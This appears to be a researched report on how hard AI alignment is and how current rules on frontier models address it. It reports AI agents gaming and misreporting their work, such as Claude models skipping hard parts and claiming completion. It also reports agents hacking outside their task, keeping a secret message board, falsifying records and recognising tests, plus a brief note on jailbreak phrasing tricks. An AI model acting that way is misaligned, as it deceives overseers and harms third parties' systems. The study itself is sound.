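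A model that breaks a rule it has just stated correctly, when nobody has hinted that it should, is evidence against Garriga-Alonso's position. Some of OpenAI's agents did this when they acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then joined in. A model that kept its values while training rewarded it for abandoning them would be evidence against the pessimists, but the models trained on a constitution in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment did not keep theirs for long. Few specialists now doubt that models can understand ordinary human values, but it is much less certain that this understanding controls what they do under pressure.

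### Will current methods work on superhuman systems?

Leike is optimistic about current models but calls the alignment of superhuman ones "an unsolved problem". Once developers cannot follow a model's actions, they will be trying to raise its score on a test they cannot inspect or fully trust. Anthropic spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, and Leike reports little progress.

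Leike's plan is to hand this problem to AI models that do alignment research. Developers could still check a model that is about as good at alignment research as they are, because alignment is their own field. The plan fails if nobody can tell good alignment research from research that only looks good.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research and one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks current models already have this fault. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Redwood published in April 2026, he describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large tasks that were hard to check. The models skipped the difficult parts, reported that they had finished, and sometimes cheated without making this clear. When he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. He also had separate copies of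 the model review the work. They caught some of these problems, but persuasive write-ups fooled some of the reviewers, sometimes even when he had told them what kind of cheating to look for.

Leike and Greenblatt judged Opus 4.5 differently, largely because they looked at different behaviour. Anthropic's audits look for serious misconduct in invented situations, while Greenblatt judged whether long pieces of real work were as good as the model made them sound. His evidence is mostly his own experience with two models on tasks near the limit of their ability, and he says ordinary programming with close supervision probably causes fewer problems. But research on aligning superhuman systems would resemble his tasks more than it would resemble ordinary programming.

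Transformer reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment methods, agrees with Leike that the crucial test will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. One reason to expect such failures is that developers increasingly train agents on long tasks. A model rewarded for running a business profitably for a year would learn to gather resources and keep itself in operation. These habits would make it harder to control, and a more capable model would be better at hiding them.

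Christiano thinks that better graders and fewer opportunities for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But he does not give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find the solution as they improve. Combining methods might be safer than relying on one, but the methods could all fail together if they all depended on people's ability to recognise good work.

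*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have become more aligned by several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. For example, if a new model fails half as often but each failure does ten times as much damage, the expected damage is five times as high.

Greenblatt has made checkable forecasts about tasks that are about as hard for new models as the tasks he used were for the old ones. He gives about a 70% chance that by April 2027 the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it will have almost disappeared. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the answer, and his case would be much weaker if they didn't. Leike's plan would be in doubt if automated researchers kept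 winning approval for work that later proved wrong. So far, oversight experiments have produced modest gains when the gap in ability between overseer and system is small, and worse results when it is large. No experiment has involved a generally superhuman system.

### Will AI systems have goals of their own?

Some critics think all three of these questions start from a mistaken picture of AI. Field found two clusters of opinion among AI experts. One group sees AI as a "controllable tool" and tends to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. The other sees it as an "uncontrollable agent" and expects advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

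The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against the second picture in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades as people learned how to use them. They also distinguish a system's ability from its power. Even a system that plans brilliantly can do little until someone gives it access to bank accounts, machinery or weapons. They expect organisations to grant this access gradually, after the system has proved reliable in settings where mistakes do little harm.

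Narayanan and Kapoor treat alignment as one safeguard among many. They put more trust in protections that engineers already use with unreliable software, such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Christiano most directly about experience. They think AI systems can learn many important skills only from slow and costly use in the real world, which limits how quickly the systems can improve. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that people would have little chance of controlling it. A system that outperformed experienced managers or negotiators from its first day at work, without having practised on real cases, would be strong evidence for Christiano's view.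 The mathematical results that impressed him are weaker evidence, because a computer can check a proof without contact with the outside world. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if, as METR had found, AI progress had doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a gap between what AI can do and how much people use it.

The incidents of 2026 support parts of both views. Ordinary precautions, such as proper isolation and monitoring, would probably have prevented most of them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But two of the most experienced AI companies failed to take these precautions, which makes it harder to assume that hospitals and banks will. The AI systems also set up a secret message board and falsified their own records, which normal software does not do.

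Greenblatt's position falls between the two views. He doubts that the cheating he saw comes from a coherent hidden goal, and attributes it to a mix of habits that were rewarded in training and make a model seek the appearance of success. Yet he thinks this would eventually be catastrophic if nobody fixed it. Even a model that did not want power from the start might learn to seek the appearance of success over longer and longer periods, and then to interfere with anyone who could later discover the truth.

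The normal-technology view would lose support if well-built controls were often defeated, or if organisations handed important systems to agents that had not proved reliable. The opposite view would lose support if agents worked for years with wide freedom and their failures remained scattered accidents. Hägele and colleagues found some signs of scattered failures on long tasks, but not in settings where training had rewarded the wrong behaviour.

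### Facts, values and effort

Part of the disagreement disappears when the estimates are read with their conditions. Christiano, for instance, was estimating the chance of a takeover, not of extinction. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth and people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require it.

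| Specialist | Outcome | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, January 2026 | Human extinction caused by AI | No further progress on alignment | 5–8% |
| Greenblatt | Existential catastrophe from misalignment | International coordination and heavy spending on safety | 7% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years | Development as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
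| MIRI, 2025 | Human extinction | Someone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods | The expected outcome |

Dalrymple and Greenblatt give almost the same risk figure but disagree sharply about how hard alignment is, which is a question of fact. Dalrymple expects a risk of 5–8% if alignment research makes no more progress, while Greenblatt thinks the world would have to make a great effort to bring it down to 7%. As Transformer notes, Greenblatt has also written that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", so two people who agree about the difficulty may still give different estimates if one expects governments and companies to try harder.

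Stuart Russell, whose argument the 2023 survey put to researchers, believes that safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. In December 2025, he said companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks that society accepts from sources such as nuclear reactors. Making a 10% annual risk a million times smaller would reduce it to one in 10 million a year. Russell's view combines a factual claim that alignment can be solved, a prediction that companies will not build safe AI voluntarily, and a value judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Someone could agree that alignment can be solved but reject the prediction or the value judgment.

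Value judgments matter even at the low end of the estimates. A 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Some people would accept that risk because advanced AI might cure diseases, while others would refuse even a hundredth of it. Garriga-Alonso left the field partly because of his priorities. He still wants researchers to take obvious precautions, but he now ranks problems such as animal suffering and the welfare of digital minds higher.

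New experiments can narrow the disagreement about facts, but they cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Forecasts of how much effort will go into alignment also depend partly on decisions that governments have yet to make. Christiano, for example, said he hoped the true risk was lower than a coin flip because he hoped governments would slow development. Regulators who treated his estimate as a fixed fact about AI would overlook the effect of their own rules.

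## Whether regulation should wait for better evidence

Governments have to decide about AI rules while specialists still disagree about how hard alignment is. Two large groups of scientists have tried to tell them what is known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reviews research on AI's abilities, risks and safeguards. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Singapore Consensus, published in July, lists the research its contributors consider most urgent.

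### What joint scientific reports tell governments

The international report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to something important, such as cloud computing or a power grid. The report concluded that existing systems lacked the ability. For example, agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers to copy themselves onto.

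Experts disagree about what will happen as these abilities improve. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never become capable enough to cause it or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The paper presents both views without choosing between them, and adds that nobody yet knows how capable a model would have to be before governments should make precautions compulsory.

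Developers still cannot fully prevent models from doing obviously harmful things, such as explaining how to commit a crime. Users can sometimes get around a refusal by putting the request in the past tense or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Having a person approve an AI agent's actions helps, but people trust AI output too readily and cannot keep up with a fast system. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Unlike safety rules in aviation and nuclear power, these plans typically set no numerical limit on risk, and there is little evidence of how well they work.

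Gaps in science cause only part of the evidence dilemma, and more research may fill them. Developers also keep much of what they know about their training data and test results private, and more research will not make them disclose it. Companies that delay a release for more testing may lose customers to less careful rivals, and laws take years to pass while models improve from month to month.

The international report makes no policy recommendations. It describes the dangers of acting too early and too late, and leaves governments to weigh them against each other. It used only evidence published before December 2025, and some of its conclusions were soon out of date. It described long autonomous operation as not yet feasible, but within six months of its publication OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together.

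### Open questions from Singapore

The Singapore Consensus grew out of a meeting in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, combine the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Their priorities for alignment and control amount to a list of questions that nobody can yet answer well:

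- How can testers evaluate a model that recognises tests and may hide its abilities or aims?
- Which abilities and tendencies that undermine human control should count as red lines, and how can testers measure them?
- When developers use AI to supervise AI, how can people check the supervisor?
- How can developers keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable?
- Could AI systems that do not act as agents serve as safer guards for those that do?
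- How can authorities find out how far a company has automated its own AI research?

A common definition of "alignment" covers a system's goals, values and behaviour, but scientists do not know whether today's models have coherent goals. According to Casper and Mindermann, most researchers therefore study only whether AI behaves as intended. They also point out that tests tend to understate the danger, because a model may behave worse than anything testers find. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests missed how excessively GPT-4o flattered its users, and the model endorsed some people's unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

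Casper and Mindermann believe that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods they already had. They also believe that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

### The case for a high standard of evidence

The main participants in the debate over whether regulation should wait disagree less about the evidence than about what to do with it. Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor take different sides, but all three were in the writing group of the international report.

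*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Bommasani and 16 other researchers, argues that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit to far-reaching measures. It calls for research on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines, and for a plan that sets out in advance which policies should apply under which conditions. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues added that policy should also help generate evidence.

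A high standard of evidence can prevent expensive mistakes. Suppose a legislature had required developers in 2024 to train every model to refuse harmful requests in chats. Developers would have spent money complying, and Anthropic's later experiments suggest that this training would have done little to improve how agents behave.

If regulation waits for better evidence, someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that nobody in AI has this job. Many organisations produce evidence and the international report summarises it, but there is no established process for bringing researchers to agreement. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, take on this role and learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC authors discuss a question until they agree, instead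 of voting. They express remaining uncertainty in standard phrases tied to probability ranges, and they publish dissenting comments. If AI developers used such a scale, regulators would know what Anthropic means when it calls severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely".

The IPCC has published only six full assessments since 1988, a pace that would be far too slow for AI. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani thinks its organisers can manage this conflict of interest as they manage those among reviewers, although a dispute over regulation would involve much more money than a dispute over a paper.

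### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring evidence before regulating can block the rules that would produce that evidence. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. There is also no data on disasters that have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on its tenth launch, after nine successful missions had encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

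Casper and colleagues distinguish process rules from substantive rules, which limit what developers may do. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules now. They propose 15 objectives, none of which assumes that a particular danger is real:

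- *Institutions.* Governments set up institutes to study AI risks and keep a register of frontier models.
- *Documents.* Developers describe each model's intended behaviour, computing power, security and shutdown procedures. They assess its risks, pay for an independent assessment, explain how they will reduce the risks, and report on the model's use after release.
- *Scrutiny.* Regulators see these documents in full and the public sees an edited version. Courts may compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors, and the law protects whistleblowers.
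- *Warnings.* Developers report serious incidents promptly and label AI-generated content.

Reports on incidents and use could supply the incident rates that nobody can calculate from the cases of 2026. Requiring every developer to document risks could also change how companies behave, because a company would no longer gain by leaving risks out of its records. Lawyers often advise engineers not to write about dangers in emails, because an opponent may read them out in court. Ford's internal documents counted against it in a case over its Pinto car, which it lost in 1981.

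Casper and colleagues support their argument with historical examples. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

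These cases show that an industry can misuse calls for evidence, but not that Bommasani's group did. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas most evidence about loss of control over AI still comes from artificial experiments. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings were right, and a fair test would include false alarms. Ozone depletion is a closer parallel to AI. Chemists predicted the damage before anyone had measured it, and the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing the suspected chemicals in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole. But acting early was easier in that case because manufacturers had cheap substitutes for those sprays.

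Developers may complain about the paperwork, or fear that the reports will later be used to justify restrictions. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the reports lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded people. This is convincing for a register of models, but independent assessments cost more, and documents are useful only if a regulator has staff who can understand them.

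### The evidence that regulators receive

US agencies generally have to publish a draft of a new rule and consider the public's comments on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used these comments to study who supplies regulators with evidence. The researchers collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, excluded very short comments and mass mailings, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

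In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Tran and colleagues think this record conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. They also found little support for the fear that companies use comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material.

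The number of citations is a crude measure, because a company can describe its own tests in detail without citing anything. Companies can also influence policy through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, and comments may matter less than these other channels. A study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of cases where an agency mentioned a comment.

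About 42% of the citations to research articles were to preprints, papers that had not been peer reviewed when the comment was submitted. A regulator that accepted only peer-reviewed work would exclude these papers, and with them much of the newest research. Accepting preprints makes it more important to check who wrote them. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 39% for universities, although businesses did not cite their own work significantly more often than other organisations did.

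### Resilience or a halt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, object to basing policy on any estimate of how likely catastrophe is. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, they call it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, because there is no past data to calibrate the predictions. They also reject the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it.

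They would put more effort into resilience, preparing society to withstand failures and recover from them. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is better protected against a misaligned agent, a criminal hacker and a power cut, and its managers do not need to know which is most likely. Some people who worry more about AI also support the idea. Casper and Mindermann made resilience a separate area of research in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

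Resilience works only if people can recover. It would have helped the victims of every incident so far, but it offers little protection against an irreversible loss of control, the outcome that worries MIRI.

MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban until the public strongly supports building it and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely. Such a ban would require developers to show that their plans are safe, whereas Bommasani's standard requires supporters of a costly rule to show that AI is dangerous.

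The terms of a workable halt would also need to specify what evidence would end it. If no established process produces scientific consensus on AI, nobody can say when the condition for ending the halt has been met. The halt would be permanent if "safely" meant a mathematical guarantee for any system in any setting.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows why people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about a rule. Suppose that *p* is the chance of a serious alignment failure, *L* is the loss it would cause, *e* is the share of that loss a rule would avert, and *c* is what the rule costs. The rule is worth having if

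*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*.

The table uses invented numbers, with *L* set at 100.

| Rule | *e* | *c* | Expected benefit if *p* = 5% | Expected benefit if *p* = 25% | Worth having if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Strict limits on release | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 15 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 16.7% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 5% should support the reporting duty and reject the other two rules, because their costs exceed their benefits at that level of risk. Someone who thinks it is 25% should support any of the three. The reporting duty is cheap, so it has supporters on both sides, even though it prevents very little.

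The reporting duty may be worth much more if its reports reveal the true risk. Suppose a regulator considers risks of 5% and 25% equally likely, for an average of 15%. At that average, the limits on release have an expected benefit of 3 and a cost of 2, for a net gain of 1. If the regulator first learned the true risk, it would adopt the limits only at 25%, where the net gain is 3. That happens half the time, so the average gain is 1.5. The information is worth the difference, 0.5, or ten times the cost of the reporting duty.

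Unreliable information is worth much less. If the reports indicated the correct figure 80% of the time, they would be worth only 0.1. At 70% they would be worth nothing, because even a reassuring report would leave the estimated risk at 11%, and the regulator would adopt the limits anyway. Casper and colleagues' argument for process rules therefore depends on the quality of the reports. For example, clean results from tests that the models recognise as tests should not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

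Narayanan and Kapoor would object that *p* is a guess. This is less of a problem because a regulator only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below 10%, not estimate it exactly. A government that accepts the other numbers and rejects the limits on release is acting as if the risk were below 10%, even if it refuses to estimate it.

The objection is stronger when the possible loss is enormous. If *L* were a million instead of 100, the limits on release would be worth having at any risk above one in 100,000. Nobody can tell a risk of one in 100,000 from a risk of one in ten million, so the decision would depend on a number that no evidence could support. The formula is most useful for moderate losses and for rules whose cost and effect people can estimate.

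### How short forecasts raise the cost of waiting

In the example so far, the regulator lost nothing by waiting for information, but in reality the failure might happen before the information arrives. Suppose that reliable evidence will arrive in one year, that the danger is spread evenly over some number of years, and that the limits on release cost 2 whenever they start.

| Danger spread over | Average gain from adopting the limits now | Average gain from waiting a year and then deciding |
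|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 1.25 |
| 5 years | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 1 | 0.25 |

Waiting a year is better if the danger is spread over more than five years. If it is spread over ten years, the regulator avoids a costly mistake and gives up only a tenth of the protection, but if it is spread over two, the regulator gives up half. If starting later also made the limits cheaper, waiting would be better whenever the danger was spread over more than three years.

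Some forecasters now expect highly capable AI very soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. The update gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If these forecasts are right, a law that takes two years to pass could come into force after the systems it was meant to govern have arrived.

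These forecasts cover what AI will be able to do, not whether it will be misaligned. They are based mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecasters' views have also changed quickly. Even the one with the shortest forecast had previously given only a 50% chance of such an AI researcher before 2029. However, Todd's review of recent predictions found that most forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress.

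Haste can also make a rule worse. If rushing the limits on release halved their effect, from 0.2 to 0.1, adopting them now would lose 0.5 on average. Waiting a year for a well-designed version would then be better even if the danger were only two years away. A forecast of near-term danger is therefore a stronger argument for measures people already know how to carry out, such as incident reports and proper isolation of test systems, than for a rule whose effect depends on unsolved problems in alignment.

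## What existing rules require and what knowledge they assume

Most government rules for frontier models require developers to test, document and report, but let the developers decide how safe a model has to be.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Recital 110, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them with methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

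Legislators who write "state of the art" into a rule don't need to know which tests work. If researchers find a better way to test models that can recognise tests, developers have to adopt it even if the law stays the same, but the best existing test may still be a poor one.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks, one of which is loss of control, defined as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories also have to consider a model's tendencies, including misalignment with human intent or values and collusion with other AI systems.

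Under the code, a developer decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable, adds a safety margin for the weaknesses of its tests, and goes ahead only if the model stays within the limit. This is close to an outcome rule, except that the developer chooses the outcome. The code also requires testers to minimise the chance that a model deceives them during an evaluation, but they rarely know how many of their tests the model recognised, so they have little basis for choosing the margin.

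The EU has already had to postpone another part of the Act. An amendment moved the start of duties for software used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). One reason was that the technical standards that developers needed were not ready.

### California and New York

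California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly concerns companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The law requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI policy). The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous abilities, how it uses outside assessors, and what it does about models that might circumvent oversight inside the company.

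California chooses the subjects a company's framework must cover but lets the company write the standards. A company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so the state can enforce a promise without knowing whether it was the best one to make. But a vague promise is easier to keep. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to need a framework.

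SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- developers lose control of a model and this causes death or injury
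- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

On the facts Anthropic has published, none of its four incidents in 2026 seems to meet this definition. Claude entered real companies' systems, but nobody was hurt and the models did not hide what they were doing. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, because some agents falsified their records. The law exempts deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not false records. Lawyers could still dispute whether the falsification showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European code has a lower threshold, giving developers five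 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, whether or not anyone is injured.

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes amendments to SB 1047 that would have required third-party audits from 2028. SB 1047 would also have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. A later Assembly analysis shows that a draft of SB 53 only required developers to disclose whether they had that ability, and the enacted list of required disclosures omits it. The Assembly called the result "a very light-touch approach".

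New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This outcome rule required an estimate of risk, although a court could have judged what was unreasonable without an exact number, as courts do in negligence cases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

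### Washington

The United States has no comparable federal law. Its main measures are an executive order, a voluntary accord, and bills that Congress has not passed.

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists the order's aims as protecting computer systems from attack and American inventions from theft, and developing advanced AI. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies had already agreed to share early versions with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

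Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Fortune quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane as saying that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". However, the government has kept this framework secret, so outsiders can't say which tests it runs or what result would worry it. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework, and in November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing.

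The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic did not restore them until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, deals with alignment more directly. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.) The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

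1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

Under the accord, the companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. This is the only rule in the accord that specifies an outcome. A company could largely meet it by properly isolating its test machines, even if it did not know how to train a model that behaves well when the isolation fails.

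Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to give people confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). In Jha and colleagues' terms, this is task reliability, and the intentions that count are the company's. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, which leaves little room to define alignment more carefully. On the same day, Trump ordered his science adviser to draft a legal definition of super intelligence within 60 days (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

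The companies have since agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. By December 31, 2026, each must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have the board committee meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also write the standards that the auditors are supposed to check, and they can hire the auditors a month before those standards are in place.

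The accord creates no legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that outside evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

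The court test would be difficult to meet even if a danger were real. Anthropic knows far more about its models than the government does, yet it describes catastrophic risk mostly qualitatively. A government would probably have its strongest case after a serious incident, when blocking the model might no longer prevent the harm.

### A pass mark in China

China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. It is not yet clear whether these standards will prescribe procedures or results.

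China has used outcome rules for AI before. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, which listed 31 kinds of risk in generated text, including political content that the state forbids. A company had to put at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to its chatbot, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The chatbot also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions in a separate set that it was supposed to refuse.

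A test like this works well statistically because it tolerates many failures. A chatbot that answers acceptably 88% of the time has only about a 3% chance of reaching the pass mark on 1,000 questions, while one that does so 92% of the time has about a 99% chance. The state also chose the target itself, which avoided the argument over whose values count. But companies wrote their own question banks, and a score on chat questions is little evidence of what an agent would do with a company's passwords. A pass mark that allows 100 bad answers in 1,000 would be useless for a failure that must almost never happen.

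### The knowledge behind each rule

| Rule | Main duty | Kind of rule | Knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Mostly process | A definition of systemic risk and tests that can detect it |
| EU Code of Practice | Set acceptable levels of risk and stay within them | Process, with an outcome that the developer chooses | A reliable test and a risk estimate |
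| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents | Process | A definition of a reportable incident |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster reporting | Process | A definition of a reportable incident |
| June 2026 order | Give the government early access to models | Process, voluntary | A reliable test of dangerous abilities |
| White House Accord | Monitor alignment, hire auditors and prevent unintended hacking | Mostly process, voluntary | A definition of alignment and a test of the controls |
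| Anthropic's draft bill | Keep a model off the market if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Outcome, for extreme cases | A risk estimate that would persuade a court |
| China's planned standards | Meet safety standards throughout a system's life | Not yet clear | A definition and a test for any standard with a pass mark |
| Hypothetical duty | Release only aligned models | Outcome | A definition, a working method, a reliable test and a risk estimate |

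Only the hypothetical duty depends on a working method of alignment. Under the other duties, a developer that cannot correct a model's behaviour can still restrict who uses the model, limit what it can access, or at least report what it did.

Several of the rules also allow for the possibility that they contain mistakes. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the law's definitions of frontier models and developers still fit the technology, and it must recommend changes. It must also consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. None of the main duties in the table deals specifically with groups of agents, although the European code lists collusion as something for developers to consider.

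### A duty to release only aligned models

Suppose a law had allowed companies to release only aligned models, and in 2026 a regulator had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5 qualified. The regulator would first need a definition of "aligned". Mythos 5 tried hard to complete its assigned exercise, so it was aligned with its literal task, but it put real systems at risk, which Anthropic did not intend.

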